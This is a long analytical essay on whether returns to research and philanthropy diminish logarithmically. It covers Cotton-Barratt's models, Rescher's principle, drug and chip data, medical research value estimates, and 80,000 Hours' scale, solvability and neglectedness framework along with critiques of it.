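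The gap arises because the two funders would otherwise use the dollar differently. The sole funder would spend it on the same problem next year, so spending it now gains only a one-year head start. The donor would spend it on something else, so a donated dollar adds permanently to the field's total and still brings the solution forward if success comes in 10 or 50 years. The $1.09 is also the first year's share of the donor's $22, and the later years make up the rest.

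The two formulas give the same number only if z equals R(0), that is, if all spending to date took place this year. They rank problems in the same order, other things being equal, if the fields are growing at the same rate. Suppose two fields have each spent $100 billion in total, but one grows by 5% a year and the other by 20%. The sole funder's formula gives a dollar the same value in both fields, while the donor's formula gives it four times as much value in the slower field, where annual spending is about $5 billion, compared with $20 billion in the faster one. In the faster field, other people will soon be spending so much that an early dollar saves very little time.

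### Testing the assumptions

Cotton-Barratt assumed that other funders would not react to the extra dollar. He expected this to be roughly right, but said it could be wrong in either direction. If each dollar leads others to withdraw 50 cents straight away, fusion research returns $11 per dollar instead of $22. If it leads others to add a dollar, the return is $44. Timing also matters, because money that arrives early has more chances to bring the solution forward.

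The formula also requires a benefit that lasts. Breaking a cipher to read a single message, for example, has no continuing value if nobody will use the method again. Cotton-Barratt also assumed that a year with the solution is worth the same in today's money whenever it comes, as it would be if the benefit grew with the economy. If fusion were worth a constant $1,000 billion a year, a 3% discount rate and 5% spending growth would reduce the return to about $14.

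The most doubtful assumption is that success could come at any scale of effort. Cotton-Barratt himself points out that a problem may include a large, predictable and unavoidable task, or may have a slow but reliable solution that limits the total effort needed. A commenter on the 2022 forum post used COVID-19 vaccines as a counterexample. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not noticeably improve the chance of vaccinating billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would.

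Cotton-Barratt accepts that another $100 will not produce a fusion reactor today, but argues that this matters little because the money still brings a later solution forward. This is a good reply if success is impossible for only a short time. One year without any chance of success lowers the return on fusion by only about 5%, but 20 such years, with the annual chance unchanged after that, lower it by more than 60%, to about $8. He advised using the formula only where a solution is plausible within a decade or two.

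### Problems with a deadline

All these calculations value work only for bringing a solution sooner. But some problems have to be solved by a certain date, and a method for controlling a dangerous technology is worth nothing if it arrives after the catastrophe. When a reader asked how to apply the formula to existential risk, Cotton-Barratt replied that comparing such risks with other goods would need extra tools. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) avoided that comparison by comparing only different kinds of work on existential risk.

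With a deadline, an extra dollar makes a difference only if the work done in time would otherwise have fallen just short of D. The threshold and the box can stay the same, so returns are still logarithmic. But the benefit no longer starts whenever the solution arrives, and nobody can rely on others to solve the problem later. The right divisor is therefore total spending up to the deadline, rather than annual spending or cumulative spending to date.

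If a problem has the same spending and odds as fusion but a deadline in 20 years, total spending will have reached about $265 billion by then. An extra $1 billion therefore raises the chance of success in time by 0.11/265, or about 0.04 percentage points. If the deadline is in 50 years, the total will be about $1,150 billion and the same money adds only 0.01 points. Someone who used the fusion formula for the 20-year case, with the whole value of avoiding the catastrophe in place of the annual benefit, would divide by $5 billion instead of $265 billion and overestimate the value of a dollar 53-fold.

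*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), a forum post by the user finm, applies the same model to problems that must be solved in time. It warns against estimating the difficulty as a single figure and then, if one more push would reach that figure, crediting the push with the whole value of success. When the difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, most pushes either fall short or turn out to have been unnecessary.

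How other funders react also matters more when there is a deadline. In the second of his two 2015 models, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today will still be 1% larger at the deadline. An extra $1 billion on top of $100 billion then adds about 0.11 percentage points, whenever the deadline falls. Cumulative spending to date is again the right divisor in this model.

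He used both models to compare safety research aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with research aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away. The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. If current work doesn't change how much others do, work on the early scenario is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3 times as much as work on the later one. If work attracts more work, the comparison depends on the amount already done, which was three times as large for the later problem. Work on the early scenario is then worth 0.66 times as much.

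Cotton-Barratt warned that these results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If marginal value instead fell with the square root of total effort, the factor of ten would shrink to 3.2, and the 3.3-fold advantage of work on early AI would almost disappear.

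## The argument that whole research fields give logarithmic returns

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Nicholas Rescher inferred logarithmic returns from the history of natural science, in which scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially.

The inference takes only a little algebra. If scientists make *a* discoveries a year and resources grow at rate *g*, then *t* years bring *a* × *t* discoveries and multiply resources by e^(*gt*). Eliminating *t* gives

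discoveries = (*a*/*g*) × ln(R/R₀)

where R₀ is the starting level of resources and R is the level now. American research spending grew by about 10% a year after the Second World War, which doubles it roughly every seven years. If scientists had made ten first-rate discoveries a year throughout, each doubling would have brought about 73.

Rescher attributed the pattern to the limits of scientific instruments. Once scientists have found what they can with one generation of equipment, they need a more powerful one, which costs several times as much. Cotton-Barratt thought this explanation worked only in fairly restricted domains.

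The data also do not show whether the extra resources caused the discoveries. When resources grow at a steady rate, every doubling takes the same number of years, so a constant number of discoveries per doubling is also a constant number per year. The record would look the same if discoveries came with time regardless of resources, in which case extra funding would produce no additional discoveries.

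Cotton-Barratt reasoned in the opposite direction, from a model to the data. The model gives a reason why more resources should bring more discoveries and identifies the features of a field that make returns logarithmic. He could therefore apply the law to fields with no record of progress to examine, if they seemed to have those features.

### A field as a collection of problems

Cotton-Barratt meant his "law of logarithmic returns" to cover research fields, sets of related policies to lobby for, and series of improvements in an industry, as long as each problem is a one-off and not too similar to the others.

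The benefit of solving a single problem, such as fusion, arrives all at once, so the logarithmic curve describes only the benefit people expect. In a field with many problems, these jumps average out, so the actual benefit should follow the curve too.

Cotton-Barratt gives each problem its own difficulty and benefit. He assumes that the difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable. Suppose a field has ten problems at each order of magnitude, each worth one unit, and people solve the easiest first:

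| Difficulty of each problem | Effort to solve all ten | Total effort so far | Total benefit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,110 | 40 |

Each tenfold increase in total effort adds about ten units, so each doubling adds about three. This is the box model with actual problems, instead of probabilities, spread across the orders of magnitude.

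The result assumes that problems are spread evenly across orders of magnitude of difficulty. If each order of magnitude held twice as many problems as the one before, tenfold effort would cut marginal value to about 17% of its starting level, compared with 10% under logarithmic returns. The result also assumes that a problem's benefits are unrelated to its difficulty. If a problem 100 times as hard were typically worth ten times as much, benefits would grow with the square root of effort, and tenfold effort would cut marginal value only to 32%. Cotton-Barratt notes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the biggest benefits, which would make returns diminish faster than logarithmically. He found his assumptions reasonable for many areas, but he did not measure the difficulty and benefits of problems in any actual field.

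He also assumes that the benefits are not too heavy-tailed, meaning that no discovery is far more valuable than the next best. If one discovery accounts for most of a field's value, progress will jump when someone makes it, even if the field also contains many smaller problems. For such a field he recommends the model for a single problem, or perhaps a hybrid of that model and the one for whole fields.

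### The order in which people choose problems

Researchers do not always solve the easiest problem first, so Cotton-Barratt considered what would happen if they knew either more or less about the problems they faced.

- **Best ratio first.** People who know every difficulty and benefit start with the problem that offers the most benefit per unit of effort. Returns are still roughly logarithmic over a central range, provided that benefits vary less widely than difficulties.
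- **Easiest first.** People who know the difficulties but not the benefits work upwards from the easiest problem, as in the table above.
- **All in parallel.** People who know nothing divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems.

He expected the efficiency of real research to fall between the cases of perfect knowledge and total ignorance. He conjectured that people who know the benefits but not the difficulties do best by working on everything in parallel, with effort in proportion to benefit, but he did not analyse the returns.

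When people choose the best ratio first, the logarithmic law makes marginal value inversely proportional to total effort. Halving the standard that projects must meet should therefore double the total amount of work worth funding, a prediction that a funder could check. Returns diminish more slowly in Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell's spending, so halving the standard there would multiply that amount by more than six.

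Working in parallel causes the largest departure from the law. Cotton-Barratt tested it in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The first has a difficulty of 1, and each later problem is 1.05 times as hard as the one before. The hardest has a difficulty of about 125, and solving all of them takes about 2,610 units of effort. (He gives 2,484, which is the total for the first 99.) Because the problems are equally valuable, the easiest one always has the best ratio of benefit to difficulty.

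| | Easiest first | All in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved after 1,000 units | 80 | 58 |
| Effort per further solution at that point | 51 | 34 |
| Problems solved after 2,000 units | 94 | 81 |
| Effort per further solution at that point | 101 | 47 |
| Fall in marginal value between the two points | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold |

Under logarithmic returns, doubling the effort should halve marginal value. This happens when people start with the easiest problems, but when they work on all the problems in parallel, marginal value falls only by a factor of about 1.4, because each solved problem leaves fewer to share the effort and the remaining ones advance faster. With 200 problems, far more remain unsolved after 2,000 units of effort, and marginal value falls by a factor of 1.9.

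A newcomer can therefore achieve more in a field that chooses its problems badly than in one that chooses them well. After 2,000 units of effort, the parallel field has solved fewer problems, but solving another takes less than half as much effort, partly because people have already done much of the work on the unsolved ones. A donor who knows only how much effort a field has received could misjudge its marginal value by a factor of two.

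Cotton-Barratt doubted that this distortion matters much in practice, because the number of open questions in a field usually grows as people work on it. He mentioned the classification of finite simple groups, a huge mathematical project with a definite end, as a possible exception. His reply removes the distortion, but it contradicts the model's assumption that the stock of problems is fixed. If solving one problem reveals several easy new ones, returns will diminish more slowly than the law predicts.

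### Drug approvals

If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its output should grow linearly over time. Cotton-Barratt used this prediction to compare the law with data. Exponential growth in resources is common, because it occurs in any field that receives a fixed share of an economy that grows at a constant rate.

The steady flow of new drugs in the United States roughly fits the prediction. The comparison counts approvals, so anyone who uses it to value research has to assume that a typical new drug does as much good today as one did decades ago. They also have to assume that drugs became more expensive to find because companies had already developed the easier ones. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that other causes might be involved. If the length of clinical trials limited the rate, for example, approvals could arrive just as steadily, and extra money might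 not produce more.

A curve that flattens more slowly than a logarithmic one may fit better. Bloom and colleagues found that effort rose ninefold and productivity fell fivefold between 1970 and 2015, which implies that annual approvals nearly doubled. With logarithmic returns and effort growing at a steady rate, annual approvals would have stayed constant. If total approvals instead followed a power of total effort, the exponent would be about 0.27, and a tenfold increase in effort would cut marginal value to about 19% of its earlier level.

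### Experience curves and Moore's law

Each time manufacturers double their production of a good, the cost of a unit tends to fall by a fixed percentage, which varies between goods. If the fall is 20%, a product that starts at $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Economists call this an experience curve.

The law of logarithmic returns predicts this pattern under two extra assumptions. The first is that manufacturers put effort into learning in proportion to how much they produce. The second is that the effects of their breakthroughs multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Each doubling of production then brings the same number of breakthroughs and the same percentage saving. If each breakthrough instead saved a fixed number of dollars, the $100 product would be free after five doublings.

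Cotton-Barratt considered both assumptions plausible, but an experience curve records only costs. Costs could fall along the same curve if breakthroughs came faster than the law predicts but each saved a smaller percentage than the last.

Moore's law follows if we also assume that semiconductor production grows exponentially, because costs then fall by a fixed percentage every year. Cotton-Barratt concluded that essentially the same process produces rapid progress in chips and rising costs in drug development, although people usually assume that the causes are very different. In his account, the results differ because advances in chips multiply together, while new drugs only add to the existing ones.

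This explanation lets the same law account for steady output if advances add up and exponential output if they multiply, which makes the law harder to refute. Comparing it with data is a test only if someone decides beforehand which kind of advance the field produces.

### Income and quality of life

Cotton-Barratt's last example comes from welfare economics, where data suggest that quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. If so, raising someone's consumption from $1,000 to $2,000 a year improves their life about as much as raising it from $50,000 to $100,000.

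He explains this by treating the ways to improve a life as a collection of problems. Clean drinking water and a mansion differ enormously in cost and somewhat less in how much good they do, so people buy the water first. He expects the pattern to hold except at the top and bottom of the scale.

The analogy with research is loose, because people pay for water every year, but a research problem only has to be solved once. The data cover annual spending, while the model for research fields uses total effort to date. The data support the general idea that people take the best opportunities first, but they are poor evidence about discoveries. The logarithm is also only one of a family of curves that economists often use, in which marginal value falls with some power of consumption.

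### How well the data can distinguish the curves

Cotton-Barratt compared the general shape of the data with the law and did not test rival curves against it. Over a limited range, several concave curves look much alike. Suppose three people each fit a different curve to a field whose effort has grown tenfold, and all three curves match the output at the start and the end:

| Curve | Share of the gain achieved when effort had grown 3.2-fold | Gain from the next tenfold increase, compared with the first | Marginal value after a hundredfold increase from the start |
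|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 50% | 1.0 times | 1% |
| Fourth root | 43% | 1.8 times | 3.2% |
| Square root | 36% | 3.2 times | 10% |

In the middle of the range, the logarithm and the fourth root differ by only seven percentage points, which noisy counts of drugs or discoveries could easily hide. But after a hundredfold increase, their marginal values differ by a factor of three, so the choice between them matters most when a donor compares fields of very different sizes.

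Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, found that nineteenth-century mathematics and physics fitted Rescher's principle except in their early phases, when a square root seemed to fit better. The relation between manpower and first-rate contributors also fluctuated strongly, so the principle describes long periods better than short ones.

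### The value of medical research

Cotton-Barratt used medical research to show how the law can produce a figure. He supposed that resources for the field grow by 3% a year and that research adds six months of healthy life expectancy every decade, or 0.6 months a year. Each 3% increase in resources therefore brings 0.6 months. At that rate resources double in 23.4 years, so

gain per doubling = 23.4 × 0.6 = about 14 months

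The figure also implies that progress would slow in a field that stopped growing. With 3% annual growth, total past spending is about 33 times the annual budget. If the budget then stayed constant for 33 years, the total would double and the annual gain would fall by half, to 0.3 months. Rescher expected science as a whole to slow down in this way once its resources stopped growing.

Cotton-Barratt had already used this reasoning in August 2014 to estimate the value of a dollar spent on medical research. He was then director of research at Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. Max Dalton, a research intern, wrote up the result in Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014), which measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

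The world was spending about $270 billion a year on medical research. Cotton-Barratt raised this to $600 billion to include talent and progress in other fields, such as computer hardware. He guessed that medical progress adds 0.05 QALYs to a person's expected lifetime total every year, and that 3 billion people benefit. Because this is a gain per lifetime, he counted it only for the one person in 70 who dies in a given year:

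0.05 × 3 billion / 70 = about 2.1 million QALYs a year

This year's research also brings later discoveries forward, but under logarithmic returns the benefit of that lead shrinks at the rate at which resources grow, here 3% a year. Adding up all future years gives 1/0.03, or about 33 times the first year's benefit. One year of research is therefore worth about 70 million QALYs, at a cost of about $8,500 each. (Giving What We Can also gives 110 QALYs per million dollars, but its own inputs imply about 117.)

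This calculation divides a year's benefits by a year's spending, which gives a result close to the marginal value. A year's spending is only about 3% of the cumulative total, so the first and last dollars of the year have almost the same effect.

Giving What We Can reported a 90% interval of $2,000 to $36,000 per QALY. Most of that uncertainty comes from inputs other than the shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt thought medical progress might add between 0.15 and 1.5 QALYs per person each decade. With the other inputs unchanged, the cost per QALY is about $28,000 at the low end of that range and $2,800 at the high end. Increasing the growth rate from 2% to 5% raises the cost from about $5,600 to $14,000.

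If total benefits grew with the square root of cumulative effort, the lead would fade half as fast and the cost would be about $4,200. Replacing the logarithm changes the answer only by a factor of two because the estimate starts from medicine's recent rate of progress and uses the curve only to determine how long the benefits last. An estimate for a field without a measured rate of progress would lack this starting point. The estimate for medicine also assumes that spending causes the progress. If the progress would have come anyway, an extra dollar would add no benefit.

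Giving What We Can concluded that rich countries were probably spending too little on medical research, since by its account Britain's National Health Service would typically pay up to about $50,000 per QALY. But it also concluded that donors could do more good by funding the best direct interventions, such as bed nets or deworming. It expected some research to do much better than the average, especially research on diseases such as malaria and schistosomiasis, which attract little money because the people who suffer from them are poor.

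Dalton then estimated the returns to research on diseases of the developing world, using the methods for problems of unknown difficulty. He measured benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life that people lose to illness and early death. He estimated that this research would avert 13.9 DALYs per $1,000, or one DALY for about $72, and his median estimates for certain diseases were almost ten times better. DALYs differ from QALYs, but by far too little to explain the gap between $72 and $8,500. Cotton-Barratt thought the figures suggested that carefully targeted research on neglected diseases could do more good per dollar than the best direct health interventions, although Dalton warned that the figures were very uncertain.

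## How 80,000 Hours put logarithmic returns into its framework

In 2014, 80,000 Hours had not yet decided how much weight to give neglectedness when comparing problems. Its tentative research notes from that year, *Neglectedness and impact*, contain no logarithmic curve. In them, 80,000 Hours argued that someone who cares about an outcome K times as much as society does should expect about K times the usual return from investing in it.

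Suppose $1,000 buys either a basket of ordinary goods or a ten-unit reduction in animal suffering, and society values the two equally. A donor who cares ten times as much about animals as society does would value that reduction as much as ten baskets. Diminishing returns are needed only to explain why society stops investing in each good once another dollar would do as much elsewhere. K depends on the donor's values, not on the size of the field.

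How large a donor thinks the field should become depends partly on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, someone who cares ten times as much about animals would want society to spend ten times as much on them. If marginal value were instead inversely proportional to the square root of spending, that person would want society to spend a hundred times as much.

80,000 Hours restricted the result to opportunities that society almost takes. Society may ignore an opportunity completely because it is worthless, in which case multiplying its value by K would not improve it.

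### The 2017 revision

80,000 Hours first presented its scoring framework in 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for the movement's ideas. People then scored solvability by qualitative judgement. On 13 February 2017, the charity announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* that it would define solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources should solve. It suggested that a doubling might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but solve only another 1% of the problem where progress is slow.

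The announcement credits Cotton-Barratt's work "in particular". It doesn't mention the productivity study, though 80,000 Hours could have known about it, since Marginal Revolution had discussed a draft two months earlier.

The revised framework has three terms:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

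The terms are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person on both sides, so the formula is an identity. It holds for every problem, whether its returns diminish, stay constant or increase.

Writing the terms as functions of the field's size makes it easier to see where an assumption about returns could enter. If U is the value of solving the whole problem, R is the resources it receives and G(R) is the good they do, then

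G′(R) = U × [R × G′(R) / U] × 1/R

Here G′(R) is marginal value and the term in brackets is solvability, measured for a small increase in resources. Cotton-Barratt's kB/z has the same structure. Returns are logarithmic only if solvability stays constant as R changes.

### Scoring a problem

80,000 Hours converts each estimate into points, adding two points for every tenfold increase, so that people can add scores instead of multiplying estimates. This logarithmic scale is only a convenience and would work just as well if returns were constant.

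Consider a problem with these scores:

| Factor | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Solving the problem would remove a 10% risk of extinction | 16 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem | 4 |
| Neglectedness | 100 people work on it full time | 8 |
| Total | | 28 |

Multiplying the estimates directly gives the effect of one more person:

10% × 1% / 100 = 0.001%

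80,000 Hours gives the same 0.001%, or ten microdooms, for a score of 28. It calls such conversions extremely approximate and prefers to compare scores with one another. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. A separate personal-fit score, from 0 to 4, can raise a problem by the same factor for someone exceptionally well suited to it.

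80,000 Hours published scores for a range of problems, and *Best problems to work on?* plotted them as points in three dimensions. Its profiles also contain estimates that readers can convert into scores. One older profile of AI risk gave roughly a 10% chance of a severe, even existential, catastrophe within 100 years and put funding at about $100 million a year. On the rubric, these estimates score 16 for scale, or a little less because not every severe catastrophe is existential, and 6 for neglectedness. A later profile counted about 300 people working on the problem. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts risks from advanced AI at the top of 80,000 Hours' list and estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. With 1,000 people instead of 100, the total in the table falls from 28 to 26, and one more person averts one microdoom instead of ten.

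Dividing the effect of a doubling equally among the people added gives their average effect. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum showed the resulting error with a village that receives cash transfers. Each villager gains 9 units of wellbeing from $2,000, 12 from $3,000, 14 from $4,000 and 15 from $5,000, which ends poverty. Doubling the transfer from $2,000 to $4,000 adds 5 units, or a third of the problem. An extra $1,000 is half of that doubling, so the formula gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units, but the villager actually gains 3. 80,000 Hours told another critic that solvability is really an elasticity, meaning that it applies to small percentage increases. The formula is exact under that interpretation.

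Uncertainty about the estimates causes a larger error, according to *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*. Suppose a doubling is equally likely to solve 0.1% or 10% of a problem. The scores are 2 and 6, and their average of 4 corresponds to 1%. But the two percentages average about 5%, so someone who averages the scores undervalues the problem by a factor of about five. Adding scores can also mislead when the factors are correlated, for example if the problems that turn out to be largest also turn out to be hardest.

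### What happens when the field grows

Suppose the field in the example grows from 100 people to 1,000. Its neglectedness score falls by two points under any returns curve, but its solvability score depends on the curve:

| How progress grows with effort | Share solved by a doubling at 1,000 people | Solvability score | Total score | Value of one more person, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
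| As the logarithm | 1% | 4 | 26 | 10% |
| As the square root | 3.2% | 5 | 27 | 32% |
| In proportion | 10% | 6 | 28 | 100% |

Anyone who updates only the headcount is implicitly assuming the first row. If they believed in constant returns, they would also raise solvability by two points, and the total would stay the same.

In practice, 80,000 Hours seems to have worked close to the first row. A critic who looked at its published scores in 2018 found that solvability was nearly constant across problems, so neglectedness explained much of the difference in total score. The similar solvability scores could reflect a judgement about each problem, but people who already believed that returns were logarithmic would probably have given similar scores too.

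80,000 Hours defends the assumption in one sentence, referring to "good theoretical and empirical arguments" that returns diminish and "most likely diminish logarithmically". It names no study in the article's text or notes. 80,000 Hours wrote most of the article in 2017 and made quick updates in October 2019, so the sentence could be older or newer than the working paper on research productivity.

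The article also defines solvability as a share of either the whole problem or what remains of it. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of the whole problem, seven doublings solve 70% of it, but if each solves 10% of what remains, seven solve only 52%, and returns diminish a little faster than logarithmically. At 1% per doubling the difference is negligible, since seven doublings solve 7% under the first definition and 6.8% under the second.

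80,000 Hours' rule for counting effort conflicts more seriously with constant solvability. The 2017 revision counts only direct effort, meaning resources intended to solve the problem. Little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, for instance, but much other biomedical research contributes indirectly. 80,000 Hours gives such problems a lower solvability score, because doubling a small direct effort barely changes the total effort.

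Suppose a field has $10 million of direct funding and $1 billion of equally useful indirect funding, and each doubling of the total solves 10% of the problem. Doubling the direct funding solves only 0.14% of the problem. If direct funding later reaches $1 billion, doubling it solves 5.8%. Solvability has risen about 40-fold, although returns to total funding have stayed logarithmic. The value of an extra dollar has only halved, but someone who assumed constant solvability would estimate that it had fallen 100-fold.

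### How far solvability can vary between problems

Even if solvability is constant within a problem, it can differ between problems. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa argued that problems are roughly similar in solvability. Kwa imagines someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times larger than another but replies that it might be 100 times less tractable, which Kwa thinks is a much stronger claim than it sounds. 80,000 Hours' rubric allows scale to vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and solvability by four, but Kwa expects solvability to vary by only two or three among problems that people spend time analysing.

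The illustrative AI problem above, at 1% per doubling, is at the pessimistic end of Kwa's range. If each doubling removes 1% of the original risk, ten doublings remove 10%, so raising the workforce from 100 to about 100,000 would leave 90% of the risk. Kwa thinks a thousandfold increase in resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

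Kwa lists several kinds of exception. Hauling away a pile of rubbish costs money in proportion to the pile's size, so doubling the budget has no special significance. Teleportation may be physically impossible, and even if it is possible, extra researchers would not know where to start. A commenter pointed out that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, said much the same about the core problem of AI risk. If they were right, AI safety would fall under Kwa's exceptions and its solvability could be far below 1%.

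Another commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming the conclusion. The commenter's example was two equally large problems in which extra money does equal good, but one receives a thousandth of the other's resources. By the identity, their solvabilities must differ 1,000-fold. Kwa replied that the argument assumes only that solvability does not change much with a problem's own neglectedness, and justified this as Cotton-Barratt had, with a threshold of unknown size. To someone who knows nothing specific about the two problems, that makes such a pair unlikely, though still possible.

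Kwa and a commenter also disagreed about a school student who has spent 100 hours on a hard mathematics problem without solving it. Kwa put the chance of success in the next 100 hours above 1%, because the student might find a trick. The commenter thought it could easily be lower if the student could not learn new material and had tried every tool they knew. By one rough count in the comments, 20 alignment researchers working half time for five years had put in 100,000 hours without agreeing on a solution. Kwa later accepted that the chance could easily be below 1% for some kinds of problem, but thought an entire academic subfield was less likely to get stuck than a student, because it can learn new methods.

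A third commenter accepted the post and described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", an estimate to start from before learning anything about a problem's structure. The commenter thought a much smaller class of problems showed actual logarithmic progress from many small contributions. This view is more modest than the Cotton-Barratt law for whole fields, under which progress itself should follow a logarithmic curve over a reasonable range.

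### Who cites the productivity study

In the post, Kwa refers readers to Cotton-Barratt but does not cite Bloom and colleagues. Kwa adds evidence from mathematics, where mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while their number grows exponentially. Like Rescher's inference from the history of science, this evidence cannot separate the effect of more mathematicians from the effect of time. If the percentage refers to conjectures that are still open, it also fits a curve in which each doubling solves a constant share of the remaining problem.

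80,000 Hours makes a weaker claim in the popular version of its framework. In *Want to do good?*, a chapter of its career guide, it explains diminishing returns with fruit pickers who start on the lowest branches, and adds in a note that they will generally be the norm. The chapter does not mention logarithms or the study.

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, relies on comparisons of funding. He notes, for example, that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on preventing pandemics and $6 billion to $10 billion on climate change. Todd implicitly uses a logarithmic curve when he argues that money should go about 20 times as far in helping the world's poorest people because they are 20 times poorer than the poor in rich countries. But that curve relates income to wellbeing and has nothing to do with research.

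The clearest use of the study for this purpose is in a forum comment. A post of November 2018 questioned whether returns to altruistic spending diminish at all, and a commenter replied with eight considerations. One was that research and development shows systematic diminishing returns across fields and in the productivity of the world economy, for which the commenter linked to a study. The poster responded by discussing the study's figures for Moore's law, which match the 18-fold rise in researchers that Bloom and colleagues report. The poster calculated that each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors to a chip as in the early 1970s, and argued that altruists should care about absolute gains, such as the number of lives saved, rather than percentages. Guzey and colleagues made nearly the same calculation in their critique three years later.

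In another forum discussion, a commenter wrote that the study seemed to show that ideas are surprisingly easy to find. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that ideas naturally get harder to find. He uses this to predict that science and some of the arts will stagnate unless population growth or AI supplies more minds. He does not use it to compare causes.

The surviving texts contain little about the study, even though it fits the argument well. They trace the assumption of logarithmic returns to Cotton-Barratt's models. People cite the study later, to defend diminishing returns when someone challenges them. It supports only the general claim that progress gets harder, and the 2018 commenter did not use it to choose a logarithm over any other curve.

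### Objections to favouring neglected problems

Feng explains in a forum essay on the framework that neglectedness indicates marginal value only if returns diminish as resources increase. Some critics doubt that they do. Others accept that returns diminish but doubt that one can tell from a field's size how far they have diminished.

Some research is useful only once it is complete. A vaccine that is nine-tenths developed protects nobody, and an almost reliable method of controlling an advanced AI system might still permit a catastrophe. A critic argued in 2017 that diminishing returns hardly matter for such problems, because if a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, someone has to do both the easy and the hard parts, and every hour contributes equally.

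80,000 Hours deals with these problems by scoring probabilities, so a 10% chance of solving everything counts the same as a certain 10% reduction. Returns can then be logarithmic in expectation, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, but only while people don't know how much work the breakthrough needs. Suppose everyone knows that a vaccine programme needs $50 billion. If governments have committed $49 billion and no more is coming, the next billion is worth as much as the whole programme. If they have committed only $10 billion, the same billion is worth nothing, so the more crowded problem is the better one to fund.

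Economists have reason to expect diminishing returns in competitive markets, because a firm whose unit costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and will keep expanding until those costs stop falling. The 2018 critic pointed out that research institutes and charities lack this mechanism. An institute that would be more effective at twice the size has to persuade donors of that, and few donors can check, so it could remain stuck at a size where returns are still increasing.

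The commenter who cited the productivity study replied that returns cannot keep increasing, or even stay constant, at a large scale. Someone may occasionally be able to save a life for $100, but $1 trillion spent at that price would save 10 billion people, more than are alive. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area. It adds that the first people to work on a problem also discover whether it is worth working on, which raises the value of early work. These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns eventually, but they don't show what happens when a field grows from ten people to 50.

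A low budget can be evidence that a problem is less worth funding, because other donors may know something about it. If all donors shared the same values, knew the same facts and always funded the best available option, they would move money between problems until an extra dollar did equal good in each. Nobody could then infer the value of an extra dollar from the size of a field, and the problems with no funding would be the worst ones. Real donors are less informed and less consistent than this, but their choices are still some evidence whenever they are partly right.

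80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. The 2018 critic proposed looking for those reasons directly, especially when a problem affects groups whose interests most people undervalue. This returns to the 2014 argument. Farm animals and future generations cannot vote or buy things, so low spending on helping them is weaker evidence that the work is useless than low spending on a new kind of battery would be.

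Two fields of equal size can be at very different points on their curves of diminishing returns. Building a robust system of global governance involves far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, so it should take far longer to use up the good opportunities. Critics objected that 80,000 Hours still counted the US government's $8 billion of annual spending on climate change as an argument against working on it. One critic said that, as far as anyone had shown, the field might have room for $10 billion before returns began to fall.

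The framework can represent a field whose returns have barely diminished, since such a field should have a high solvability score, but the scorer may not give it one. Caspar Oesterheld also argued in 2017 that returns diminish more slowly for larger problems. 80,000 Hours later replied that his points probably narrowed the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order, and that overall it already thought the gap was smaller than the raw scores implied.

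A high score is also a reason to send the next person to a problem, but it doesn't show how many people should follow. Someone who thinks 100 more people would eliminate a risk will value the next person very highly but want only 100, while someone who thinks the risk is much harder to reduce will value the next person less but may want thousands.

Anyone who knows all three terms already knows the marginal value, so critics ask why people should consider neglectedness when they could estimate that value directly. The economist Lant Pritchett did so when he compared research on economic growth with a direct anti-poverty programme that produced $1,720 of benefits for every $1,000. He assumed that all the world's economists had cost $300 billion over 50 years, and that China's change of economic strategy had produced $14 trillion of extra output. If economists had raised the chance of that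 change by even 4 percentage points, they had done more good per dollar than the programme. He did not need to compare how much funding the two fields received.

However, Pritchett's figure is an average over every economist who worked in those 50 years. A graduate deciding whether to become one more economist needs the marginal value, and has to make an assumption about returns to estimate it.

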